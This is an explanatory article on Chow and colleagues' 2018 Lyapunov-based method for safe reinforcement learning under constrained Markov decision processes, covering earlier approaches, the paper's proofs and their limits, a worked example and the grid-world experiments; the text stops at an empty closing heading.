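# Chow et al.'s Lyapunov-based approach to safe reinforcement learning (2018)

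## The problem of staying safe while learning, and the methods before 2018

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yinlam Chow, Ofir Nachum, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, all then at Google, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. It is about agents that learn by trial and error and must keep a running total of harm, such as the number of collisions, under a fixed limit while they learn. The main idea is to replace the limit on a whole run with one linear condition on the agent's choice in each state. Any behaviour that meets the condition in every state also keeps the whole run within the limit, so the agent can improve in steps without passing through an unsafe stage.

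### Reinforcement learning and its hazards

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to improve a numerical score. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $x$, picks an action $a$, incurs a cost $c(x,a)$ and moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $P(x'|x,a)$. Chow and colleagues minimise costs, while much of the literature maximises rewards, but a reward is a negative cost. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting that gives the probability $\pi(a|x)$ of each action in each state. In the paper's setting, every run ends in a terminal state after at most $\overline{T}$ steps.

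The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected total cost from there to the end of the run. To compute it, one can start with any guess $V$ and improve it with the Bellman operator:

$$T_{\pi,h}[V](x) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\Big[h(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big]$$

The operator adds the cost $h$ of the current step to the estimated cost from the next state onward. Applying it repeatedly moves any initial guess towards the true value function, the only function it leaves unchanged. The cost $h$ can be anything that accumulates step by step, including harm. Dynamic programming alternates this kind of evaluation with switching to better actions, and it requires knowing $P$. Reinforcement learning does much the same using estimates from experience.

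In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named "safe exploration" as a research problem because an agent has to learn by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet understand. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some fraction of the time. At worst, a random action in an Atari game loses the player a life, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Engineers can hard-code an escape manoeuvre for the helicopter, and Amodei and colleagues agree that this works when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all in advance. They doubt that it would work for an agent running a power grid.

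Penalizing bad outcomes does not remove the problem either. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent must break the rules often enough to learn from the penalties.

### What "safe" means here

The word has several meanings in this field. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five, among them never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, and always being able to get back to states already visited. Chow and colleagues use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a standard model that adds two ingredients to the ordinary one. The constraint cost $d(x) \ge 0$ is the harm that the agent incurs in state $x$, and the safety budget $d_0$ is the most harm allowed, in expectation, over a run from the starting state $x_0$. The problem is then

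$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{C}_\pi(x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}_\pi(x_0) \le d_0,$$

where $\mathcal{C}_\pi(x_0)$ is the expected total of the objective cost $c$ under policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{D}_\pi(x_0)$ is the expected total of the constraint cost $d$. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the paper's word for a feasible policy is "safe". The authors prefer a limit on the whole run to a limit on particular states and actions because they find it the more natural way to state safety in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance.

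The safety constraint limits an average, so single runs may exceed it. If the limit is 5 collisions, a policy that hits nothing in 95 runs out of 100 and hits 100 obstacles in each of the other five averages exactly 5 and counts as safe. Because harm is never negative, the constraint also limits how often very bad runs occur, but only loosely, since up to one run in ten can still have 50 or more collisions. Gu and colleagues describe stricter alternatives, such as requiring the total to stay under the limit with a stated probability, or limiting the cost of every step. Dalal and colleagues reject safety in expectation for robots and data-centre cooling units, because the limits must hold in every state these systems visit.

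A CMDP can recover some of that strictness. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues show how to cap the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. They add one bit of memory, $s$, to the state. It starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 once the agent has visited the hazard. The new constraint cost is $s \cdot d(x)$, with $d(x)=1$ inside the hazard and 0 elsewhere, so only the first visit adds 1 to the total. Each run's total is therefore either 0 or 1, so the expected total is the probability of at least one visit. The drawback is that the extra bit doubles the size of the state space.

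With $d_0 = 0.01$, a feasible policy enters the hazard in at most one run in a hundred, on average. Safety "during training" means that every policy the agent tries while learning is feasible. An agent that trains for a thousand runs under that limit could still enter the hazard up to ten times, on average.

### Earlier ways of solving the constrained problem

For a small and fully known model, linear programming gives an exact answer. Instead of action probabilities, one solves for $\rho(x,a)$, the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The expected total cost, $\sum \rho(x,a)c(x,a)$, and the expected total constraint cost, $\sum \rho(x,a)d(x)$, are both linear in $\rho$. The remaining constraints require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it. Dividing $\rho(x,a)$ by the expected total number of visits to $x$ gives the policy's probability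 of taking action $a$ in that state.

If the model is right, no unsafe policy ever runs, because the agent never has to try anything out. But a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four moves has about 2,500 unknowns, and the computing time grows with the cube of that number. Chow and colleagues note that nobody had a clear way to extend the approach to an unknown model, where learning is needed.

The Lagrangian method is the usual alternative. It puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on harm and looks for a balance point of

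$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{C}_\pi(x_0) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{D}_\pi(x_0) - d_0\big).$$

With the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, this is an ordinary problem with per-step cost $c + \lambda d$, which any standard algorithm can handle. The learner raises $\lambda$ when its policy exceeds the constraint limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The weakness of this method is that $\lambda$ rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit. The theory guarantees a feasible policy at convergence, but not during training.

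Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) observed this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower zone. It roughly kept to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run, and then the constraint cost rose faster than the penalty coefficient could adjust. A very high starting coefficient kept a simpler simulated robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Choosing a fixed coefficient by hand was no easier. With a coefficient of 1, the four-legged robot massively violated the constraint, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

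Surrogate methods avoid the Lagrange multiplier and replace the limit $d_0$ on total expected constraint cost with a stricter condition that dynamic programming can handle. In the step-wise version, the expected constraint cost of the next step may never exceed $d_0/\overline{T}$. Over at most $\overline{T}$ steps, the total cannot exceed $d_0$, so if the starting state has no constraint cost, every policy that meets the condition is feasible, including those used during training. The condition is severe, though. With a limit of 5 obstacle hits and runs of up to 200 steps, the agent may step onto an obstacle with a probability of at most 2.5% at each step, even where crossing one obstacle would save a long detour and stay within the limit.

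Gábor and Kalmár proposed another surrogate in 1998, based on a super-martingale, a quantity that moves in only one direction on average. It raises the remaining constraint cost to $d_0$ wherever the true figure is lower, giving an overestimate that dynamic programming can compute. If the lowest achievable overestimate at the start is within the budget, all policies that attain this minimum are feasible. The algorithm picks the one with the lowest objective cost, so the objective only breaks ties among policies already selected for caution. Because the surrogate overestimates the constraint cost, this test can fail even when feasible policies exist.

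Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, was built for large neural networks, unlike the linear program and the surrogates. It adjusts the network's parameters in small steps. At each step it looks for the policy with the best estimated reward among those that keep the estimated constraint cost within the limit and stay within a distance $\delta$ of the old policy. The estimates use only states that the old policy visited, so the agent does not have to run a new policy to find out whether it is acceptable.

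Chow and colleagues describe CPO's policies as safe during training. The guarantee that Achiam and colleagues themselves prove is weaker. After an exact update the constraint cost can exceed the limit by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that shrinks the weight of later costs, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected constraint cost in the worst state. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ that comes to about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, too loose to reassure anyone by itself. The working algorithm adds further approximations, and it includes a recovery step for when an update lands outside the limit. In the simulated robot tasks CPO nevertheless stayed close to the limit, and it did so far more steadily than the Lagrangian method. The complaint in the 2018 paper is a different one: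 CPO's convergence is hard to analyse, and its recipe is hard to carry over to other kinds of reinforcement learning.

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues corrects the policy's actions one at a time, without changing the learning algorithm. Before training, a neural network learns how a safety signal, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, responds to an action over a single step, using a model that is linear in the action. When the policy proposes an action that would push the signal past its threshold, the layer substitutes the nearest action that would not. If at most one threshold restricts the action at a time, a short formula gives the substitute.

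In Dalal and colleagues' simulations, the agent never violated a constraint during training. But the data for the one-step model came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended whenever the agent broke a constraint, so some violations may only have moved to this earlier phase. The method also looks just one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues defend this for physical systems where actions have quick effects, and they concede that avoiding all violations may be intractable in general. The method does not handle a budget that the agent can use now or save for later.

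### Lyapunov functions in control and in learning

A ball rolling across a flat floor continually loses kinetic energy to friction, which is enough to conclude that it will stop, without working out where or when. In this example from Perkins and Barto's *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), the kinetic energy is a Lyapunov function. A classical Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the decrease holds in all states whose number is at most some level $c$, a system that starts among those states never leaves them and eventually comes to rest, so checking single steps is enough to establish its long-term behavior.

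Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to make learning agents reliable. In one task, an agent had to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. They designed two controllers that each added at least a fixed amount of energy to the pendulum per step, and let the agent learn only when to switch between them. The pendulum was therefore guaranteed to reach the energy it needed within a bounded number of steps, whatever the agent did, even if it explored at random.

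The agent restricted by the energy rule swung the pendulum up in every trial. Over the first ten learning trials, it took 25.4 seconds on average, compared with 317 seconds for an agent with the least built-in knowledge. By the end of training, the second agent was faster, averaging 18.7 seconds in tests compared with 21.0 for the first, because the fastest swing-up sometimes requires braking the pendulum to turn it around sooner, which the energy rule forbids.

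Fifteen years later, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used a Lyapunov function to make exploration safe. Their agent may try unfamiliar actions only where it can still get back to a safe resting point. It keeps a statistical model of the system with error bars, and it treats a region as safe only if the Lyapunov function decreases there even in the worst case within those error bars. As new data shrink the error bars, the safe region grows. With high probability, the agent never leaves the region from which it can return.

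The method trained a policy to control a simulated inverted pendulum without letting it fall. It needs an initial policy that is stable near the resting point, and it has to check that the Lyapunov function decreases on a grid of states, so the computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

Chow and colleagues object that earlier work in this line designed Lyapunov functions by hand, with no general recipe, and that nobody had used them to express the constraints of a CMDP. The first criticism fits Perkins and Barto well. It is slightly unfair to Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose theory assumes that someone supplies the function but whose experiments used the policy's own value function. The second applies to both, since a pendulum's energy or its distance from rest doesn't measure how much of a collision budget remains. The Lyapunov function in the 2018 paper does bound the constraint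 cost still to come, and Chow and colleagues compute it from a policy already known to be feasible.

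## What the paper proves, and under which assumptions

The method needs a feasible policy to start from, the baseline $\pi_B$. Chow and colleagues suggest finding one by minimising the constraint cost alone, which is an ordinary unconstrained problem. If even that policy exceeds the budget $d_0$, no feasible policy exists. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and a known model, so all values are exact.

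### One condition per state

A Lyapunov function for the baseline is a function $L$ that is never negative, equals zero in the terminal state, and meets two conditions:

$$T_{\pi_B,d}[L](x) \le L(x) \;\text{ in every state } x, \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0.$$

One can think of $L(x)$ as an allowance for the constraint cost that the agent may still incur, on average, from $x$ to the end of the run. The first condition requires the allowance in $x$ to cover the constraint cost of the current step plus the average allowance in the next state when the agent follows the baseline. The second requires the allowance at the start to be no larger than the safety budget.

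Now consider any other policy $\pi$ that satisfies the first condition in place of the baseline, meaning that $T_{\pi,d}[L](x) \le L(x)$ in every state. These policies form the induced policy set, and each of them is feasible. The Bellman operator preserves order, so applying it to both sides gives $T^2_{\pi,d}[L] \le T_{\pi,d}[L] \le L$, and further applications never increase the result. Repeated application converges to the true expected constraint cost $\mathcal{D}_\pi$, so $\mathcal{D}_\pi(x_0) \le L(x_0) \le d_0$.

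Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, prove the same thing by following the agent through a run. For any number of steps $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k} d(x_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(x_{k+1})\big] \le L(x_0).$$

On average, the harm so far plus the remaining allowance $L$ never exceeds the initial allowance. Since $L$ is never negative, the average harm alone can't exceed the initial allowance either.

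Because $L$ stays fixed while the algorithm searches for a new policy, the condition in state $x$ involves only the action probabilities in $x$, and it is linear in them. The algorithm can therefore change the policy in every state at once without checking how the changes combine.

### Sharing out the unused budget

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's own expected constraint cost, $\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}$. It is too strict to be of much use, because the new policy may then never choose a riskier mix of actions than the baseline in any state, even if most of the budget is unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost $\varepsilon(x) \ge 0$ to each step:

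$$L_\varepsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T^*-1} d(x_t) + \varepsilon(x_t) \,\Big|\, \pi_B, x\Big],$$

where $T^*$ is the length of the run. The baseline now meets the first condition with exactly $\varepsilon(x)$ to spare, since $T_{\pi_B,d}[L_\varepsilon](x) = L_\varepsilon(x) - \varepsilon(x)$. The second condition becomes a limit on the total:

$$\sum_x n_B(x)\,\varepsilon(x) \le d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0),$$

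where $n_B(x)$ is the expected number of visits to $x$ per run under the baseline. The right-hand side is the unused budget.

Many choices of $\varepsilon$ satisfy this. Chow and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum $\sum_x \varepsilon(x)$, which is a linear program. Their reason is that a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a larger induced policy set, with a better chance of containing the optimal policy. The solution puts the whole unused budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If $\varepsilon$ must instead be the same in every state, the largest possible value is

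$$\varepsilon = \frac{d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\sum_x n_B(x)},$$

the unused budget divided by the expected length of a run. If the expected length is expensive to compute, one can divide by the upper bound $\overline{T}$, which gives a smaller and still safe $\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon$ and $L_\varepsilon$ in hand, a small linear program in each state gives the new policy:

$$\min_{\pi(\cdot|x)} \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,Q(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a) \le \varepsilon(x).$$

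Here $Q(x,a)$ is the expected objective cost of taking action $a$ in $x$ and then following the baseline, and $Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + \varepsilon(x) + \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a) L_\varepsilon(x')$ is the expected total of $d + \varepsilon$ for the same choice. The constraint is a rearrangement of $T_{\pi,d}[L_\varepsilon](x) \le L_\varepsilon(x)$. Under it, switching from the baseline's actions to the new ones may raise this total by at most $\varepsilon(x)$.

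### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration (SPI) repeats this step, with each new policy as the next baseline.

```
SPI
start with a feasible policy π
repeat:
    compute the expected constraint cost of π
    choose ε to fit the unused budget, and compute L
    compute Q, the objective cost-to-go under π
    in every state, solve the small linear program
    replace π with the result
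```

Safe value iteration (SVI) skips the full evaluation of the objective and updates a running estimate.

```
SVI
start with any estimate Q and a feasible policy's L, with ε = 0
repeat:
    in every state, let π be the mix of actions with the lowest
        average Q among those that L allows
    Q(x,a) ← c(x,a) + average of Q under π in the next state
    choose ε to fit the unused budget of π, and recompute L
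```

Chow and colleagues prove three properties of SPI. First, if the current policy is feasible, so is the next one. Second, the objective cost never rises from any state, because the current policy is itself in the induced set and the linear program can only match or improve on it. Third, the sequence of policies converges, provided one adds a strictly concave term to the program for $\varepsilon$ and a strictly convex term to the policy step. Chow and colleagues explain in the published version that these terms mainly serve to break ties. For SVI, they prove feasibility and convergence, but not steady improvement.

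They prove no general guarantee that either algorithm reaches the optimal policy. Their appendix does include a formula for how far SPI's final policy can be from the optimum,

$$\overline{T}C_{\max} - \Big(\sum_k \max\{0, b_k\} + \mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}(x_0)\Big),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest objective cost of a single step and $b_k$ is a lower bound on the change in objective cost at iteration $k$. SPI never raises the cost, so no $b_k$ is positive and the sum is zero. What remains, $\overline{T}C_{\max} - \mathcal{C}_{\pi_0}(x_0)$, is smallest for the worst starting policy, which makes no sense as a bound for costs. The formula would make sense for rewards.

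### A worked example

Suppose the agent starts in state $s$ and can go around to a safe cell $u$ or across to a hazard $h$ with $d(h) = 1$. The run ends after either cell. The total objective cost is 4 for going around and 2 for going across, and the budget is $d_0 = 0.5$. The optimal policy goes across half the time, at an average cost of 3.

Start SPI from the baseline "always around". It incurs no constraint cost, and each run visits two states, so the constant choice is $\varepsilon = 0.5/2 = 0.25$. This gives $L(u) = 0.25$, $L(h) = 1.25$ and $L(s) = 0.5$. If the new policy goes across with probability $p$, the condition in $s$ is

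$$1.25\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) \le 0.5,$$

so $p$ can be at most 0.25. The objective favours going across, so SPI picks $p = 0.25$. The new baseline leaves 0.25 of the budget unused, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.125, and the next policy has $p = 0.375$. Each iteration uses half of what is left. The probability approaches 0.5 without exceeding it, so every policy on the way is feasible.

The placing of $\varepsilon$ matters as much as its size. In this example, for the baseline "always around", the general condition is

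$$p \le \frac{\varepsilon(s)}{1 + \varepsilon(h) - \varepsilon(u)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Putting the whole 0.5 on $s$ and nothing elsewhere gives $p \le 0.5$, and SPI reaches the optimum in one step. Now add $\varepsilon(h) = 1$. The baseline never visits $h$, so this uses none of the budget, and the sum of $\varepsilon$ has tripled. But the limit on $p$ drops to 0.25. A larger $\varepsilon$ has shrunk the induced set, contrary to what Chow and colleagues say, because it makes the hazard look more harmful than it is.

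The linear program for $\varepsilon$ has this problem. With the baseline "always around", it has no maximum, because $\varepsilon(h)$ can grow indefinitely without using any of the budget. If the baseline instead goes across with probability $q$ between 0 and 0.5, the program assigns all of $\varepsilon$ to $h$, the least visited state. The condition then becomes $p \le q$, so SPI makes no progress. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether $\varepsilon$ had to be constant, and in this example the constant choice works while the unrestricted program doesn't.

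A constant $\varepsilon$ also penalises long routes. If a harmless detour takes ten steps more than the baseline's route, its total of $d + \varepsilon$ is $10\varepsilon$ higher, so a single update can give it a probability of at most 0.1. This penalty disappears with a discount factor $\gamma$ and runs that never end, because a constant $\varepsilon$ then adds the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, everywhere. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) point out in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* that one can then use the ordinary constraint cost in place of $Q_L$. In that setting, a larger constant $\varepsilon$ does always enlarge the induced set.

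A small change to the example shows that SPI can converge to a suboptimal policy. A coin toss now sends the agent to one of two crossings, $s_1$ or $s_2$, which work like $s$. Going across lowers the objective cost from 4 to 2 at $s_1$, and from 8 to 2 at $s_2$. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy always goes across at $s_2$ and never at $s_1$, for an average cost of 3. SPI with a constant $\varepsilon$, starting from "always around", raises the probability of going across equally at both crossings, because both get the same $\varepsilon$. The probability approaches 0.5 at each, for an average cost of 4. By then the whole budget is in use and $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. The per-state conditions don't allow more risk at $s_2$ in exchange for less at $s_1$.

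Feasibility at every step does not rule out optimality in general. According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ni and Kamgarpour achieved both in CMDPs in 2025 using a different method, based on a logarithmic barrier.

### The optimality theorems

Chow and colleagues do prove optimality under an extra assumption, that the baseline is close to an optimal policy $\pi^*$. The argument begins with Lemma 1: for some $\varepsilon$, the function $L_\varepsilon$ equals $\mathcal{D}_{\pi^*}$, the optimal policy's own expected constraint cost. That $\varepsilon$ is

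$$\varepsilon(x) = \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big) \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a)\,\mathcal{D}_{\pi^*}(x').$$

(The appendix has the opposite sign, but this error doesn't affect the bounds that follow.) In the first example, it is 0.5 at $s$ and zero elsewhere, which is the placement that reached the optimum in one step. But computing it requires knowing $\pi^*$, and it can be negative in some states, where the baseline would fail the first condition.

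So Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound on its size,

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = 2\,\overline{T}\,D_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the highest constraint cost of a single step. $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in state $x$, meaning the amount of probability one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. Assumption 1 requires this bound to be small:

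$$\overline{T}\,\varepsilon^*(x) \le d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon^*(x) \le D_{\max}\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

in every state $x$, where $r$ is the highest expected constraint cost of any policy from any state, divided by $\overline{T} D_{\max}$. Under this assumption, Theorem 1 states that $L_{\varepsilon^*}$ is a valid Lyapunov function and that its induced set contains an optimal policy. Theorem 2 adds that ordinary dynamic programming, restricted to that set, finds an optimal policy.

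One reviewer objected that nobody can compute whether a baseline is close to the unknown optimum. Chow and colleagues concede that checking this is difficult. Mhamed and Gu likewise say that convergence to the optimum is possible only "under strict restrictions".

The problem goes deeper than that. Although neither the paper nor its reviewers draw this conclusion, the paper's own formulas imply that Assumption 1 almost never holds in a case where it would help. Write $\mathrm{TV}$ for the largest value of $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ over all states. The first of the two inequalities then requires

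$$2\,\overline{T}^2 D_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV} \le d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

Lemma 1 gives a limit in the other direction:

1. At the starting state, Lemma 1 says that $\mathcal{D}_{\pi^*}(x_0) - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ equals the expected total of its $\varepsilon$ over a run of the baseline.
2. In each state, $\varepsilon(x)$ is the change in an average when one moves a probability of at most $\mathrm{TV}$ between actions. The numbers in that average lie between 0 and $\overline{T}D_{\max}$, so $\varepsilon(x)$ is at most $\overline{T}D_{\max}\mathrm{TV}$. This is half the bound that Chow and colleagues use.
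3. A run has at most $\overline{T}$ steps, so $\mathcal{D}_{\pi^*}(x_0) - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0) \le \overline{T}^2 D_{\max}\mathrm{TV}$.
4. If the optimal policy uses the whole budget, then $\mathcal{D}_{\pi^*}(x_0) = d_0$, and the unused budget $d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ is at most $\overline{T}^2 D_{\max}\mathrm{TV}$. Assumption 1 requires it to be at least twice that. Both can hold only if $\mathrm{TV} = 0$, which means that the baseline is already the optimal policy.

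In the first example, $\overline{T} = 2$ and $D_{\max} = 1$. For a baseline that goes across with probability $q \le 0.5$, the distance to the optimum and the unused budget are both $0.5 - q$. Assumption 1 therefore requires $8(0.5 - q) \le 0.5 - q$, which is true only when $q = 0.5$.

In the remaining case, the optimal policy does not use the whole budget, and the constraint does not change the lowest achievable objective cost. If some infeasible policy had a lower objective cost, one could mix a little of it into the optimal policy (by mixing their expected visit counts, the variables of the linear program for CMDPs). The mixture would have a lower objective cost than the optimal policy and still fit within the budget, contradicting its optimality.

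*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) restates the assumption with a discount factor and keeps the factor of 2, so the same argument applies there.

Chow and colleagues describe Theorem 2 as, to their knowledge, the first result to connect Bellman's principle of optimality with optimality in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). The principle, which underlies dynamic programming, says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) weakens their claim, because it had already examined a 1996 example of a CMDP that violates the principle and restored a form of it by subtracting the budget used on the way to each later state.

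None of this affects safety. The proofs that SPI and SVI keep every policy feasible do not use Assumption 1.

### The bound on the length of a run

Another reviewer pointed out that the fixed bound $\overline{T}$ on the length of a run, which must hold for every policy, is a much stronger assumption than it looks. It rules out loops altogether, because if the agent can ever return to a state, some policy can repeat the loop any number of times with positive probability, and no fixed bound holds. The reviewer added that the experiments seem to violate this assumption. They do, because an agent in a grid world can step back and forth between two squares.

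In the published version, Chow and colleagues answer that the assumption is standard for problems of this type, that learning algorithms usually cut runs off after a fixed time, and that a discount factor can replace the bound. A time limit restores the theory, but strictly only if the state includes the number of steps taken. The same square at two different times then counts as two states, so no state repeats, but the state space becomes much larger. With a discount factor, the constant choice becomes $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0))$, the form used in the 2019 paper. Discounting also changes the safety constraint, because harm late in a run counts for less.

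The feasibility result does not require the bound. Mhamed and Gu's inequality holds after any number of steps, so the expected constraint cost stays within $L(x_0)$ even if the agent keeps returning to the same states. Choosing a constant $\varepsilon$ requires only that the baseline's runs have finite expected length.

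## The authors' own experiments, from a grid world to an office robot

### Planning with a known model

Chow and colleagues first tested SPI and SVI on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where a simulated vehicle drives from one corner to a goal on the far side. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000. Each move also has a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring square instead, to imitate noisy sensors and steering. Each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost, which has a limit of 5. A run lasts at most 200 steps. Chow and colleagues varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

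Because the model is known, no exploration is needed, and the comparison covers only the quality of the final policy and its computation time.

Every method started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The step-wise and super-martingale surrogates stayed within the budget but barely improved on that policy. SPI and SVI stayed within the budget at every obstacle density. SPI had good returns, while SVI came close to the optimum on sparse grids but had lower returns as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget on dense grids. Chow and colleagues attribute both SVI's lower returns and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems.

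On a larger grid of 60 by 60 squares, one round of the small linear programs, covering every state, took about 25 seconds. SPI needed 60 rounds, or about 1,500 seconds in total, and SVI needed about 200 rounds, or about 5,000 seconds. The full linear program took over 9,500 seconds, so SPI was about six times as fast and SVI about twice as fast, although only the full program guarantees an optimal policy. The difference in speed should grow on larger grids, because computing time increases with the cube of the number of states for the full program and with the square for one round of SPI.

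These times depend heavily on the software. Twenty-five seconds is slow for 3,600 programs with four unknowns each. Chow and colleagues used a general-purpose solver from the SciPy package, but each program has a solution that mixes at most two actions, so a few comparisons per state would be enough to find it. A better solver might also speed up the full program.

### Learning without a model

SDQN and SDPI replace the known model with three neural networks. One estimates the objective cost to come, $\hat Q(x,a)$. The second estimates the constraint cost to come, $\hat Q_D(x,a)$, and the third the number of steps left in the run, $\hat Q_T(x,a)$, both for an agent that takes action $a$ and then follows the baseline. Because both algorithms use the same $\varepsilon$ in every state, these estimates are all they need for the Lyapunov condition:

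$$\hat Q_L(x,a) = \hat Q_D(x,a) + \varepsilon\,\hat Q_T(x,a).$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ is the estimated unused budget at the start divided by the estimated length of a run.

For every step it takes, the agent stores the state, the action, both costs and the next state. For each stored step, training moves $\hat Q_D(x,a)$ towards $d(x)$ plus the network's estimate for the next state, averaged over the baseline's actions. The network that estimates the remaining steps learns the same way, with 1 in place of $d(x)$.

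The algorithm then solves the small linear program for a batch of stored states, which gives action probabilities for those states only. To get a policy for all states, it trains a fourth network to imitate these solutions, a technique called distillation. The training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

```
SDQN and SDPI
repeat:
    act with the current policy and store each step
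    update the three estimates from a batch of stored steps
    compute ε from the estimates at the starting state
    solve the small linear program in each state of the batch
    train the policy network to imitate the solutions
```

The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the objective. SDQN, like SVI, assumes that the agent will next take the best mix of actions that the Lyapunov condition allows. SDPI, like SPI, evaluates the current policy and then improves it. SDPI can also move only part of the way to the new policy. A partial step still meets the Lyapunov condition because the condition is linear, so any mixture of two policies that meet it does too.

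For problems with many actions, Chow and colleagues suggest adding an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over several actions. The solution is then proportional to $\exp\!\big(-(Q + \lambda(x)\,Q_L)/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the term. As in the Lagrangian method, $\lambda$ is a price on harm, but here each state has its own price, and the algorithm computes it before the policy changes. (The appendix's equation for $\lambda(x)$ has a sign error. It sets a sum of non-negative terms to zero, so it generally has no solution as printed.)

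The feasibility proof no longer applies to these algorithms, because the cost estimates can be wrong and the policy network may not match the linear programs' solutions exactly. Chow and colleagues expect SDPI to keep SPI's properties if these errors are small.

Chow et al. tested both algorithms on the 25 by 25 grid with safety budgets of 1 and 5. The agent received either its position or an image of the whole map as input. After each episode of 100 steps, the networks trained on ten batches of 128 stored steps. The policy network replaced the baseline every 50 episodes.

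In all four settings, SDQN and SDPI learned policies that kept to the budget and had good returns, sometimes similar to those of the same algorithms without a constraint. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and was more likely to exceed the budget during training, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for its multiplier. With a budget of 5 and position inputs, it exceeded the budget at times during training. Learning the multiplier during training gave similar or worse results.

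These runs started from a random policy to make the tasks harder, although the method requires a feasible starting policy, so they do not show an agent that was safe from its first step. Chow and colleagues report that once an algorithm found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe.

The algorithm's theory also doesn't cover an unsafe baseline policy. If the baseline exceeds the budget, $\varepsilon$ is negative. In a state with no harm ahead, the Lyapunov condition then requires the new policy to take at least one step more, on average, than the baseline, and the extra steps do nothing for safety. The pseudocode has no step for this case. Someone who needs safety from the beginning has to supply a feasible policy. In an unknown environment, learning one by minimising the constraint cost would involve unsafe trials.

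### The reviewers' doubts

All three NeurIPS reviewers saw merit in the paper, but two doubted that the method would scale. One called the experiments "very small scale" and asked whether the method would work on standard problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other considered the algorithms very computationally demanding even on a grid. This complaint applies most directly to SPI and SVI, which solve a linear program in every state. SDQN and SDPI solve one only for each state in a batch, but Chow and colleagues do not report how long these two algorithms took to run.

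SDQN and SDPI do not need a known model for the distillation step. The paper defines $Q_L$ using the transition probabilities $P$, but in the pseudocode both algorithms build $\hat Q_L$ from $\hat Q_D$ and $\hat Q_T$, which are trained on stored steps. Neither the linear program nor the imitation step uses $P$ anywhere else. The second reviewer also concluded, after rereading the pseudocode, that a known model is needed. That mistake is understandable given the definition of $Q_L$ and a broken reference in the distillation pseudocode, which should point to the linear program.

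### From four moves to continuous actions

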